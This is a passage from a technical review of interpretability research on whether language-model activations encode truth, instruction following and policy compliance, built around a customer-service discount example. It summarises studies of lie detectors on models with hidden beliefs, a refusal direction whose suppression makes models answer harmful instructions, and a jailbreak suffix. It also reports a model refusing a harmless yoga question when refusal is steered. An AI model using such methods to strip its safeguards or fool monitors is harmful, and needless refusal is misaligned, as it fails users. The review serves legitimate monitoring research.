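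They found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, and they call such tokens the exact answer tokens. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. The first row uses no activations and scores an answer by the lowest output score (logit) that the model gave to any exact answer token.

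| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

At the last token, which compliance detectors often use, the probe does worse than the simple output score in two of the six columns. At the exact answer, it does better in all six, though only by 0.04 for Llama on TriviaQA. A policy violation may have no equivalent of an exact answer like "Hartford". If the policy requires the agent to pass an angry customer on to a person, the violation is an omission, and no token marks it.

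Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. The probes rarely beat the output score outside their own dataset, and subtracting the output score's result on the same data left little. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but this overstates the evidence for a general signal of truth, because they counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 to give credit for a signal that had reversed between datasets. A working detector with an AUROC of 0.3 would mostly flag correct answers.

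Probes did transfer between datasets that call for similar skills, from one factual recall task to another and from one common-sense reasoning task to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill, and they advise caution in deploying such detectors in varied settings. This counts against citing the paper in support of a compliance detector. A company's policies can require arithmetic for a discount, knowledge of privacy law for a data request, and a sense of tone for a complaint. If even correctness needs different probes for different skills, a single direction for all those policies seems unlikely, though each policy could still have its own.

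In another experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognize the pattern of answers. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong one. This suggests that the probes may largely pick up uncertainty, which is low when the model is confidently wrong. If so, probes would also have difficulty detecting that an agent has confidently misread its discount rule.

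For some questions in the same experiment, at least half of the model's sampled responses were statements that it could not answer. Probes recognized these questions with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88. This is the paper's only result about declining a request, and it concerns trivia questions with no policy involved.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Gekhman and colleagues raise the problem of uncertainty themselves. A probe that classifies single answers may succeed because it detects that the model is unsure, and knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. They therefore compare answers to the same question. Let $\Omega$ contain every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$. A scoring method $S$ then gets the knowledge score

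$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

which is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. "Hidden knowledge" means that a score based on the model's internal activations ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it had not come up, and had a language model mark them. The internal score came from a linear probe, which they trained on about 2,000 other questions and applied to the activation after the question and answer. They also tried three output scores, two of which appear below. One is the probability of writing the answer, and the other is the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether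 the answer was correct. These are Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
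| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *Pairs ranked correctly* | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Across all questions, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because asking Llama whether an answer was correct already worked fairly well. The equivalent in compliance checking is asking a language model to judge the conversation, so how much a probe adds may depend heavily on the model.

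The Volvo example shows that a perfect ranking may still be of little use to a detector. The probe ranked both correct answers highest but gave the top one a score of only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. A compliance detector sees a single conversation, with no alternatives to rank it against, so it has to compare its score with a threshold that works for every customer. Gekhman and colleagues did not set out to test whether probe scores can be used this way.

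Their most striking finding is that the probe can identify correct answers the model almost never writes. For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This supports the claim that activations carry the information, but it fits less well with Rachmil and colleagues' description of the information as "decision-relevant", because in these cases the model wrote something else. Orgad and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose most on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

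Both papers limit their claims to questions with clear answers. Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future research. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with a single unambiguous answer and, because of the compute required, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rachmil and colleagues describe the three works in two ways. "Output correctness" is fair for these two papers and close enough for the truthfulness part of *Representation Engineering*, but none of the three measured "task adherence and constraint satisfaction". Zou and colleagues mention instruction following as something their method could be used to find, but their experiment headed "harmless instruction-following" is the one on harmful requests.

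### Finding truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a simple way to find a direction for truthfulness without labels. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records an activation for each version, and then subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the word itself. A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each version is true, and gradient descent adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible on average:

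$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalizes uncertain predictions. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The average excludes a sixth model, which had seen most of the datasets in training. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt. One model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the method's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers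 reported whichever reading was more accurate. The method fits its weights by gradient descent, so it isn't training-free in the sense used by Rachmil and colleagues.

The loss does not depend on which answers are true. Suppose every question comes with a remark from a user who favours one of the answers. A probe that gives 1 to the version the user agrees with and 0 to the other has zero loss, even if the user is always wrong. Farquhar and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the means removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that the method then assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

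In pairs of compliant and violating conversations, the next most prominent difference could easily be politeness. Such competing features may be one reason the method did so much worse on Sadhu and colleagues' data when the layer was chosen without labels.

### Finding truth from two means

Marks and Tegmark do the reverse in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and use labels without optimization. The direction of their mass-mean probe is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They were responding in part to Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which, in their account, showed that earlier truth probes failed on statements as simple as ones containing "not". A probe that measures how closely two names are associated would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

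To rule this out, Marks and Tegmark built sets of plain statements about cities, translations and numbers, and sets of their opposites. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and the probability of the text had a correlation of 0.95 for the statements about Spanish words and −0.89 for the negated versions. A probe that had only learned to recognize likely text would therefore be mostly wrong on one of the two sets.

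Including opposites in the training data improved transfer. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on which of two numbers is larger or smaller were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words. The direction of separation also depended on model size. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model both sets separated along a common direction. These results are better evidence for a general truth direction than the results on errors, but they come from very simple statements that the models could almost certainly judge.

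For new cases of the same kind as the training data, the mass-mean probe also corrects for features that interfere with each other. It multiplies the difference of means $\theta$ by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix that describes how cases vary within each class:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} x\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. In the earlier example with tone and verdict, the difference of means was (2, 0), and a detector using it had an AUROC of only 0.75. Within each class, both coordinates rise and fall together with tone. If we add a little independent noise so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the correction turns (2, 0) into almost exactly the direction (1, −1), which separated every case correctly. The whitening detector rescales activations in a similar way.

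Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. To choose which activations to read, they replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" in the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada", ran the model on both versions, and copied single activations from one run to the other. Copying the activations at the end of the sentence changed whether the model classified it as true, so they took their directions from those activations. They then added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how much of the usual gap between false and true statements this closed.

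In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from statements about cities and their negations closed 85% of the gap, compared with 33% for logistic regression and 31% for contrast-consistent search. When trained on number comparisons instead, the three methods' directions closed only 26%, 7% and 8% respectively, even though all three probes were over 95% accurate on the same Spanish statements. High accuracy was evidently a poor guide to whether the model relied on a direction.

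A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth either. A mass-mean direction from text with likely and unlikely endings, but no truth values, closed 70% of the gap in the same model. Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they cannot explain, though they note that truth and probability are strongly correlated in these statements. They also accept that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", a possibility that Levinstein and Herrmann had raised. Their use of opposites therefore answers the objection about "not" but leaves this possibility open.

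### Lies and role-play

Work from 2026 tested truth and lie probes in harder settings, with mostly discouraging results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he checked in the models' written reasoning. The two activation probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the models' reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and part of its advantage came from the way the beliefs had been checked. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

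von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave three models personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 responses, had people review them, and tried eight existing probes. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. If the two kinds of answer come from different prompts, a probe can score well by recognizing the prompt, much as the honesty direction could have done in the experiment with honest and dishonest instructions. von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth does not go together with other concepts. Compliance data needs the same care.

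### From truth to compliance

Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude compliance from what they mean by truth. In their example, a prompt asks for an incorrect answer to what country Paris is in, and the reply is Egypt. That reply is false but complies with the prompt. Likewise, a model asked to play a conspiracy theorist complies by saying false things. A probe that tracked the persona's beliefs would be a bad lie detector, but it would at least respond to a standard set in the prompt, as a compliance detector must.

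Whether a statement is true depends on the world, but whether conduct complies depends on a rule, which may appear for the first time in the prompt. The claim that Chicago is in Canada is false whatever the prompt says, and a model can learn from its training data that Chicago is in the United States. It can't learn from that data whether refusing a 15% discount violates the policy of a firm if it has never seen the policy. A truth direction that works on thousands of statements about cities therefore doesn't show that a model can apply a rule it has only just read, or that it represents the result along a direction.

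The contrast is less sharp for some datasets. Burns and colleagues include tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another or whether a passage supports an answer, and Orgad and colleagues include similar ones. The right label in these tasks depends on text in the prompt, as it does with a policy, so these results are the closest in the truthfulness literature to rule adherence. But a high average score over many passages doesn't show that a probe's output would change if the passage changed and the sentence stayed the same.

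One could also treat adherence as a question of truth. If the model represents the truth of statements along a direction, one could add "The agent broke the discount rule" to the conversation and read the activation at the full stop. The template of Zou and colleagues works in much this way. The method would succeed only if the model could work out whether the agent broke the rule, and it would amount to asking the model to judge and reading its answer from its activations. Gekhman and colleagues give some reason to think this could be more accurate than the answer the model writes. It is less clear that their work supports a detector that reads the conversation without such a statement added.

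The method transfers more directly. Adding opposites to the training data helped separate truth from likely text. For a compliance detector, the equivalent is a calibration set that includes each conversation twice, under two rules that lead to different verdicts.

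## When encoded information bears on the model's own decision

Even a detector calibrated on both rules could depend on information that the model ignores when it acts. Rachmil and colleagues call the information "decision-relevant", which could mean any of three things:

- **Present.** Some function of the activations recovers the information on new cases.
- **Predictive.** Someone who reads the information before the model acts can forecast what it will do.
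- **Used.** The model would act differently if its activations carried different information.

Information can predict a decision without affecting it. Suppose the landscaping agent declines large discounts, and customers who want large discounts also tend to write in capitals. A probe that detects capitals would predict refusals fairly well, even if the agent would give the same answer to the same request in lower case.

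### Taking information out and putting it in

Models often encode information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training models on versions of a task that did or did not require a grammatical property, such as verb tense. Probes for the property performed similarly in both cases. One likely reason is that information an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and training puts little pressure on the model to remove information that doesn't hurt its performance.

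The removal test, which checks whether a model uses a property, subtracts the activation's projection on the property's direction $\hat d$:

$$a' = a - \langle a, \hat d \rangle\, \hat d$$

In the first toy example, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the new case at (5, 1) scored 3.8. Subtracting 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the case to (2.72, −2.04), which scores 0. Doing the same to every other case, using its own score, also brings it to 0, so the cases no longer differ along that direction.

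After one direction is removed, a property may still be readable along others, so researchers often train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until probes fail. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) stop when accuracy on test data drops below 0.55.

Elazar and colleagues introduced the removal test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). In one experiment they removed information about parts of speech from a model's activations, passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. They found that high probing accuracy for a property does not mean the model uses that property for its main task.

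If a removal test changes the model's behaviour, the cause may be general damage from removing many directions, so the test needs a comparison in which researchers remove the same number of random directions. If behaviour stays the same, a later layer may have recomputed the property from other tokens, such as those of the rule itself.

Steering, unlike ablation, adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. It shows that the model can respond to a change along the direction, but this is weaker evidence than ablation gives that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use. A large change may produce activations that no real text would. A vector can also shift a model's true-or-false answers without representing truth, as the likelihood direction did in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

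### Forecasting what a model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether a linear probe could predict a feature of Llama-3.1-8B's answer before the model began writing it. They trained the probe on the output of layer 18 of 32 at the prompt's last token.

The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Ashok and May use a validation set to find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of its predictions are right. Suppose 85 of the 100 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.7 are right, and 54 of the 60 with a confidence of at least 0.8. If these were the only two candidates, the threshold would be 0.8, and the model would handle all cases below it.

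Three of the behaviours they predicted resemble compliance in one of its senses. They told the model to refuse malicious requests, and the probe made a prediction on 83% of a set of malicious and ordinary prompts. When the model had to decline unanswerable questions, the probe made a prediction on over 44% of one dataset and over 15% of another. More than 90% of these predictions were right. The third behaviour was following a required format. When the format was JSON, a structured data format, the probe made a prediction on just over 8% of cases in two of three datasets and on none in the other. Its accuracy on JSON answers fell as low as 84%, so the 90% accuracy targeted on the validation set did not always carry over to new cases.

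The result on malicious requests is the most impressive of these, but it is weak evidence of how the model decides. A probe that detected malicious prompts would predict most of the refusals, and so would a person who read the prompts and knew the model had been instructed to refuse malicious ones.

Ashok and May also tested whether a probe can predict a model's decision before the model writes out its reasoning. On 27 classification datasets, the model had to write an explanation before its answer, and the probe predicted the answer from the prompt alone. When the probe was confident, their system returned its prediction and skipped the explanation. This cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points. On the eight multiple-choice datasets, the probe was confident on about 37% of questions on average.

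The final answer is often predictable before the model writes any of its reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect. On an easy question, the model may need the explanation to reach its answer and still reach the same answer almost every time. To test the explanation's effect, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

It is also unclear how much the probe predicts this model's answer rather than the correct one, since the two are the same whenever the model is right. The model was wrong more often when the probe mispredicted its answer, and on several datasets the system with the probe was more accurate than the model alone. Both results would be expected if the probe partly tracked the correct answer. But the probe and the model might also both be less accurate on hard questions.

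When Ashok and May trained the probes on other datasets for the same kind of task, the average loss of accuracy rose to 2.3 points. Their predictions were also worse when the model wrote longer answers. The probes were close to random at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May attribute this to the probe's inability to detect information that the model itself lacks.

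That explanation must be incomplete, because Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did predict wrong answers, including those of Llama-3.1-8B. They used open questions, which a model would rarely get right by guessing. For six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the answer began. They then computed the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it answered incorrectly. They also turned off random sampling, so the model's answer to a given prompt was fixed.

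They computed the direction on TriviaQA and compared it with two alternatives. The first was asking the model for its confidence. The second was an assessor, a classifier trained to predict which questions the model gets right, using only vectors that a separate OpenAI model produced from the question's text. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, and the last column gives the direction's range across all six models.

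| Test questions | Direction | Assessor | Stated confidence | Direction, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

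On TriviaQA, the assessor beat the direction for the other five models, so predicting a model's success on familiar questions does not require its activations. On the next four datasets, which neither method was trained on, the direction beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model that is not in the question's text.

The assessor's vectors come from a model built to represent text, not to answer questions. A stricter comparison would be to train the same kind of probe on another chat model's activations and see whether it predicts this model's answers equally well. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports a related comparison without probes. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and their predictions adapted when their behaviour changed.

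Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 160 labelled questions for a robust result on factual questions, which is encouraging for methods with small calibration sets. More data did not help on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, even though the direction transferred to sums like 5 plus 2. Directions computed on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them captured cues specific to one dataset.

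The direction may measure confidence. Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and these questions had the lowest scores, below those of ordinary wrong answers. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring mistakes was giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Ferrando and colleagues found directions that causally affect whether a model declines to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues relate their result to that work, but their own experiments show only that their direction is predictive.

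### Predicting whether a model will follow an instruction

The closest evidence on compliance comes from *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2024). The researchers based their experiments on IFEval, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement. They combined five types of instruction with a range of tasks, had four models write responses, and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether each response met its constraint. They call the resulting direction the "instruction-following dimension".

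They tested whether the probe transferred to new tasks and to new types of instruction. For the first test, the probe might be trained on requests to avoid certain words in a letter, then tested on the same instruction for a poem. For the second, it was tested on a type of instruction absent from its training data, such as a limit on the number of sentences. With activations from the point where the response begins, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types of instruction.

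A probe could do well on new tasks by recognizing the type of instruction, because models follow some types much more reliably than others. Suppose a model follows an easy type in 90 of 100 prompts and a hard type in 30 of 100. Suppose also that a probe gives every prompt of the easy type the same high score and every prompt of the hard type the same low score, so it can't distinguish prompts of the same type. The 120 successes and 80 failures form 9,600 success-failure pairs. The probe ranks 90 × 70 = 6,300 correctly and 30 × 10 = 300 incorrectly. The remaining 3,000 are ties, which count half, so its AUROC is 7,800 / 9,600 = 0.81.

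The same calculation, using the success rates that Heo and colleagues report for each type, shows that knowing only the type would give AUROCs of 0.81, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.91 for the four models. The actual probes reached 0.77, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.88. This comparison assumes that the test pooled all five types, as the description of the split suggests. Recognizing only the type would explain why the probes did little better than guessing when every test prompt was of one new type, though the comparison doesn't prove that they recognized nothing else.

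Heo and colleagues also steered the models along the direction. The share of responses that met their constraint rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than with random changes, and response quality didn't suffer. If the models relied on this direction to follow instructions, pushing them the other way should have made them follow fewer, but the effect did not differ significantly from that of a random push. So there is some evidence that the direction influences instruction following, but it is thin. The evidence also doesn't rule out that the models use some other direction, since the weights of a good probe can make a poor steering vector.

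Heo and colleagues found that the direction has more to do with how a prompt is phrased than with how hard the task or the instruction is. The word "know" in their title is therefore stronger than this finding supports. A model may do better with certain wordings, and a probe may recognize those wordings, without the model having assessed whether it will comply. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), reports that internal states help somewhat in estimating uncertainty but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

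*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports similar evidence from two robot-control models that each attempted 36 instructions 20 times. After allowing for the difference between them, the models succeeded more often on instructions whose target a probe could read more accurately from the activations. Where the probe score rose from one model to the other, success tended to rise too, but this correlation was weak (0.36, p = 0.081).

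These results don't carry over easily to rule adherence. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) distinguishes instructions, which an agent can carry out without knowing the reasons behind them, from rules, which require the agent to judge when they apply. "Use three bullet points" applies to the whole answer, while the discount rule applies only when a customer asks for a discount and requires opposite answers to requests for 15% and 30%. If a probe can't transfer from one type of instruction to another, there is little reason to expect one probe to cover a whole policy.

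### Responses that the model did not choose

Rocchetti and Ferrara extended the work of Heo and colleagues. They trained probes on nine tasks, including word counts, JSON, topic, sentiment and formality, in three models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A general probe trained on all nine tasks did worse than single-task probes. Across layers and positions, its average accuracy was 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for the single-task probes. Transfer between tasks was weak and mostly limited to related ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating separate skills rather than through a universal mechanism for checking constraints.

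They also removed the directions for one task and measured how much less accurate the probes for other tasks became. This test, which they call causal, shows which tasks share information in the activations. It doesn't show whether a model uses that information to follow instructions, because they measured the accuracy of probes and not what the models wrote.

Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes performed at chance before the response began, but their accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 once it was under way. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor constraints as they write and do not plan for them in advance. This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues' finding that success is partly predictable from the start.

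However, the experiment's design guarantees that probes fail before the response begins. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected responses beforehand from four language models and existing texts, attached them to prompts, and ran each combination through the model they were studying. Many of the violations were good responses to another prompt, such as a 20-word sentence attached to a request for five words. Half of all combinations were correct. While the model processes the prompt, its activations can't depend on the response that follows, so no probe could have predicted the label. Heo and colleagues had each model write its own responses, so their probes had an actual decision to predict.

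The swapped responses do make the later results evidence of how the model reads a response. The same 20-word sentence is correct under one prompt and wrong under another, so a probe can't classify it from the sentence alone. If a linear probe succeeds on such pairs, the model must already have combined the instruction with the response, just as it would have to combine the agent's answer with the size of the discount. The JSON task provides weaker evidence, because its example violation is malformed text that a probe could detect without the prompt.

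### Whose decision it is

Whether activations carry "decision-relevant" information depends on whose decision is meant. When a model writes, it uses its activations to choose each next token, but when it reads a finished transcript, it does the same kind of computation on tokens that are already fixed. If a probe on the activations from reading can separate compliant conversations from violating ones, this shows that the model understood the text well enough to distinguish them, but not why the agent in the transcript acted as it did.

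Activations can be recorded afterwards, because a model that reads its own transcript with exactly the same prompt and formatting computes the same activations as when it wrote the text, apart from rounding. But the landscaping agent had committed itself to an apology by the time it wrote "I'm sorry", so only activations up to that point could have influenced the choice. A detector that reads the last token of the conversation uses an activation that did not exist when the agent made that choice. Putting the transcript inside a new prompt, such as a request to assess it, changes the activations even for the same words.

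Suppose a second model reads the landscaping dialogue and judges whether the agent broke the policy. If removing a direction changes its verdict from "violation" to "compliant", the second model uses the information encoded in that direction to reach its verdict. The removal doesn't change the refusal in the transcript. If nobody asks for a verdict, the second model has no decision to make about the violation. Some surrogates in the tests by Rachmil and colleagues on DynaBench are in this position, because they only supply activations to a detector.

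Now suppose the agent itself misreads the rule and treats "up to 15%" as "less than 15%". A customer asks for exactly 15%, and the agent declines because it classes the request as too large. The agent has broken the rule, but a detector that perfectly read the information behind the refusal would label the conversation compliant, because the refusal is correct under the agent's misreading. A second model that read the rule correctly could flag the violation, using activations that had no influence on the agent.

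The agent's activations may still contain the information a probe would need to give the right label, since the words "up to 15%" are in its prompt. If so, that information would be present but unused, like the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe found but the model almost never wrote.

If a company only wants to know whether a finished conversation broke its policy, the surrogate model only needs to understand the conversation and the policy. The argument for such a detector therefore depends on how well the surrogate understands the policy, not on whether the encoded information bears on the model's own decision. If the surrogate misreads the policy in the same way as the agent, it is likely to miss the violation. This risk is greatest when the same model plays both roles.

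The premise matters to a company that wants to stop a violation before it happens, or to tell a knowing violation from an honest mistake, because it needs information from the agent's own activations before the agent acts. A direct test would take a direction from a model's activations before it makes its own choices and check whether the same direction also sorts transcripts of other agents' choices, with topic and wording matched. If it did, reading about a choice and making one would have this direction in common. If it worked only on the model's own choices, results from transcripts could not be used as evidence about the model's decisions.

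## Refusal and harmfulness in the activations

Researchers have studied the decision to refuse a harmful request more closely in activations than any other decision. Developers train chat models to make this decision, it is easy to observe, and the model makes it before writing anything. The results are the strongest evidence that something close to compliance is linearly encoded and that models use it. But in these experiments the model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so it takes extra work to find out whether the activations encode the harmfulness of the request or the model's refusal.

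### What a safety prompt changes

Companies often put a safety prompt before the user's message, telling the model not to help with harmful requests. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) considered two explanations for why this works. The prompt may help the model recognize harmful requests, or the model may already recognize them but refuse too rarely without the prompt.

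Zheng and colleagues had a language model write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb. In one pair, the harmful question is how to construct a false narrative to deceive others, and the harmless one is how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. The two sets averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so neither format nor length could distinguish them, though words like "deceive" still could. The researchers ran the questions through eight chat models of 7 billion parameters, took the last token's activation at the top layer, and plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation.

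A straight line largely separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones without any safety prompt, and adding a prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. A line in a plane cannot split 200 points in every possible way, so the separation is not an artifact of having too many dimensions. Still, the plots show the same questions that Zheng and colleagues used to fit the line, so they are weaker evidence than accuracy on new questions would be.

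The safety prompts moved harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, usually towards refusal. With Llama-2's official safety prompt, one Mistral model's rate of compliance with harmful questions fell from 65% to 20%. Llama-2-chat complied with no harmful questions even without a safety prompt, and the main effect on this model was to raise refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

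A safety prompt is a simple policy, so this experiment also shows how stating a policy can change a model's activations. The prompt made the models more likely to refuse in general, but did little to sharpen the distinction between the requests it covered and the ones it didn't. If a discount policy worked the same way, the landscaping agent would become more likely to decline requests for a 15% discount as well as a 30% one.

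Zheng and colleagues then optimized the safety prompt to move the activations for harmful questions towards refusal and those for harmless questions away from it. Optimizing the Llama-2 prompt this way cut compliance with harmful requests on another benchmark from 10.3% to 1.4%. This suggests that an activation's position along the direction matters for behaviour. However, the model chooses its next word directly from the top layer's activation, so a direction that predicts refusal there may reflect little more than the probability of starting with "I cannot".

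### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed difference-of-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at several of the tokens that the chat template places between the user's message and the model's reply. They then used 64 more instructions to choose the direction that most affected refusals while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

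They therefore chose the direction for its effect on behaviour, so it need not be a good classifier.

When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 new harmful instructions, which is evidence that they rely on it in ordinary use. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions too, which is evidence that a change along it is enough to cause a refusal. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

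Suppression barely changed the models' other abilities, which suggests that it didn't reduce refusals by damaging the models. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 2.3 points for this model. Arditi and colleagues note that this benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

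The word "single" in the paper's title may be too strong for some models, since Llama-2 can evidently still refuse many requests when this direction is suppressed. Suppressing it had much less effect when Llama-2 was given its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Qwen's default prompt is minimal and made little difference. Further analysis suggested that the content of the prompts does not fully explain this contrast.

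### Harm or the decision to refuse

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They found it by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, which can't separate these possibilities because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones.

In one experiment, they added a nonsense suffix to harmful instructions that made Qwen 1.8B answer them, and the activations' similarity to the direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions. The instructions were as harmful as before, so the direction appears to track whether the model refuses rather than whether the request is harmful. But Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction still classified jailbroken requests correctly. Both results make sense if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

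Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template, just before the reply. Both activations can reflect the whole instruction. At each token, they computed the mean activation $\mu_H$ of harmful instructions that the model refused and the mean $\mu_B$ of harmless ones that it answered. They then scored other instructions by which mean their activation $h$ was closer to in angle:

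$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_B)$$

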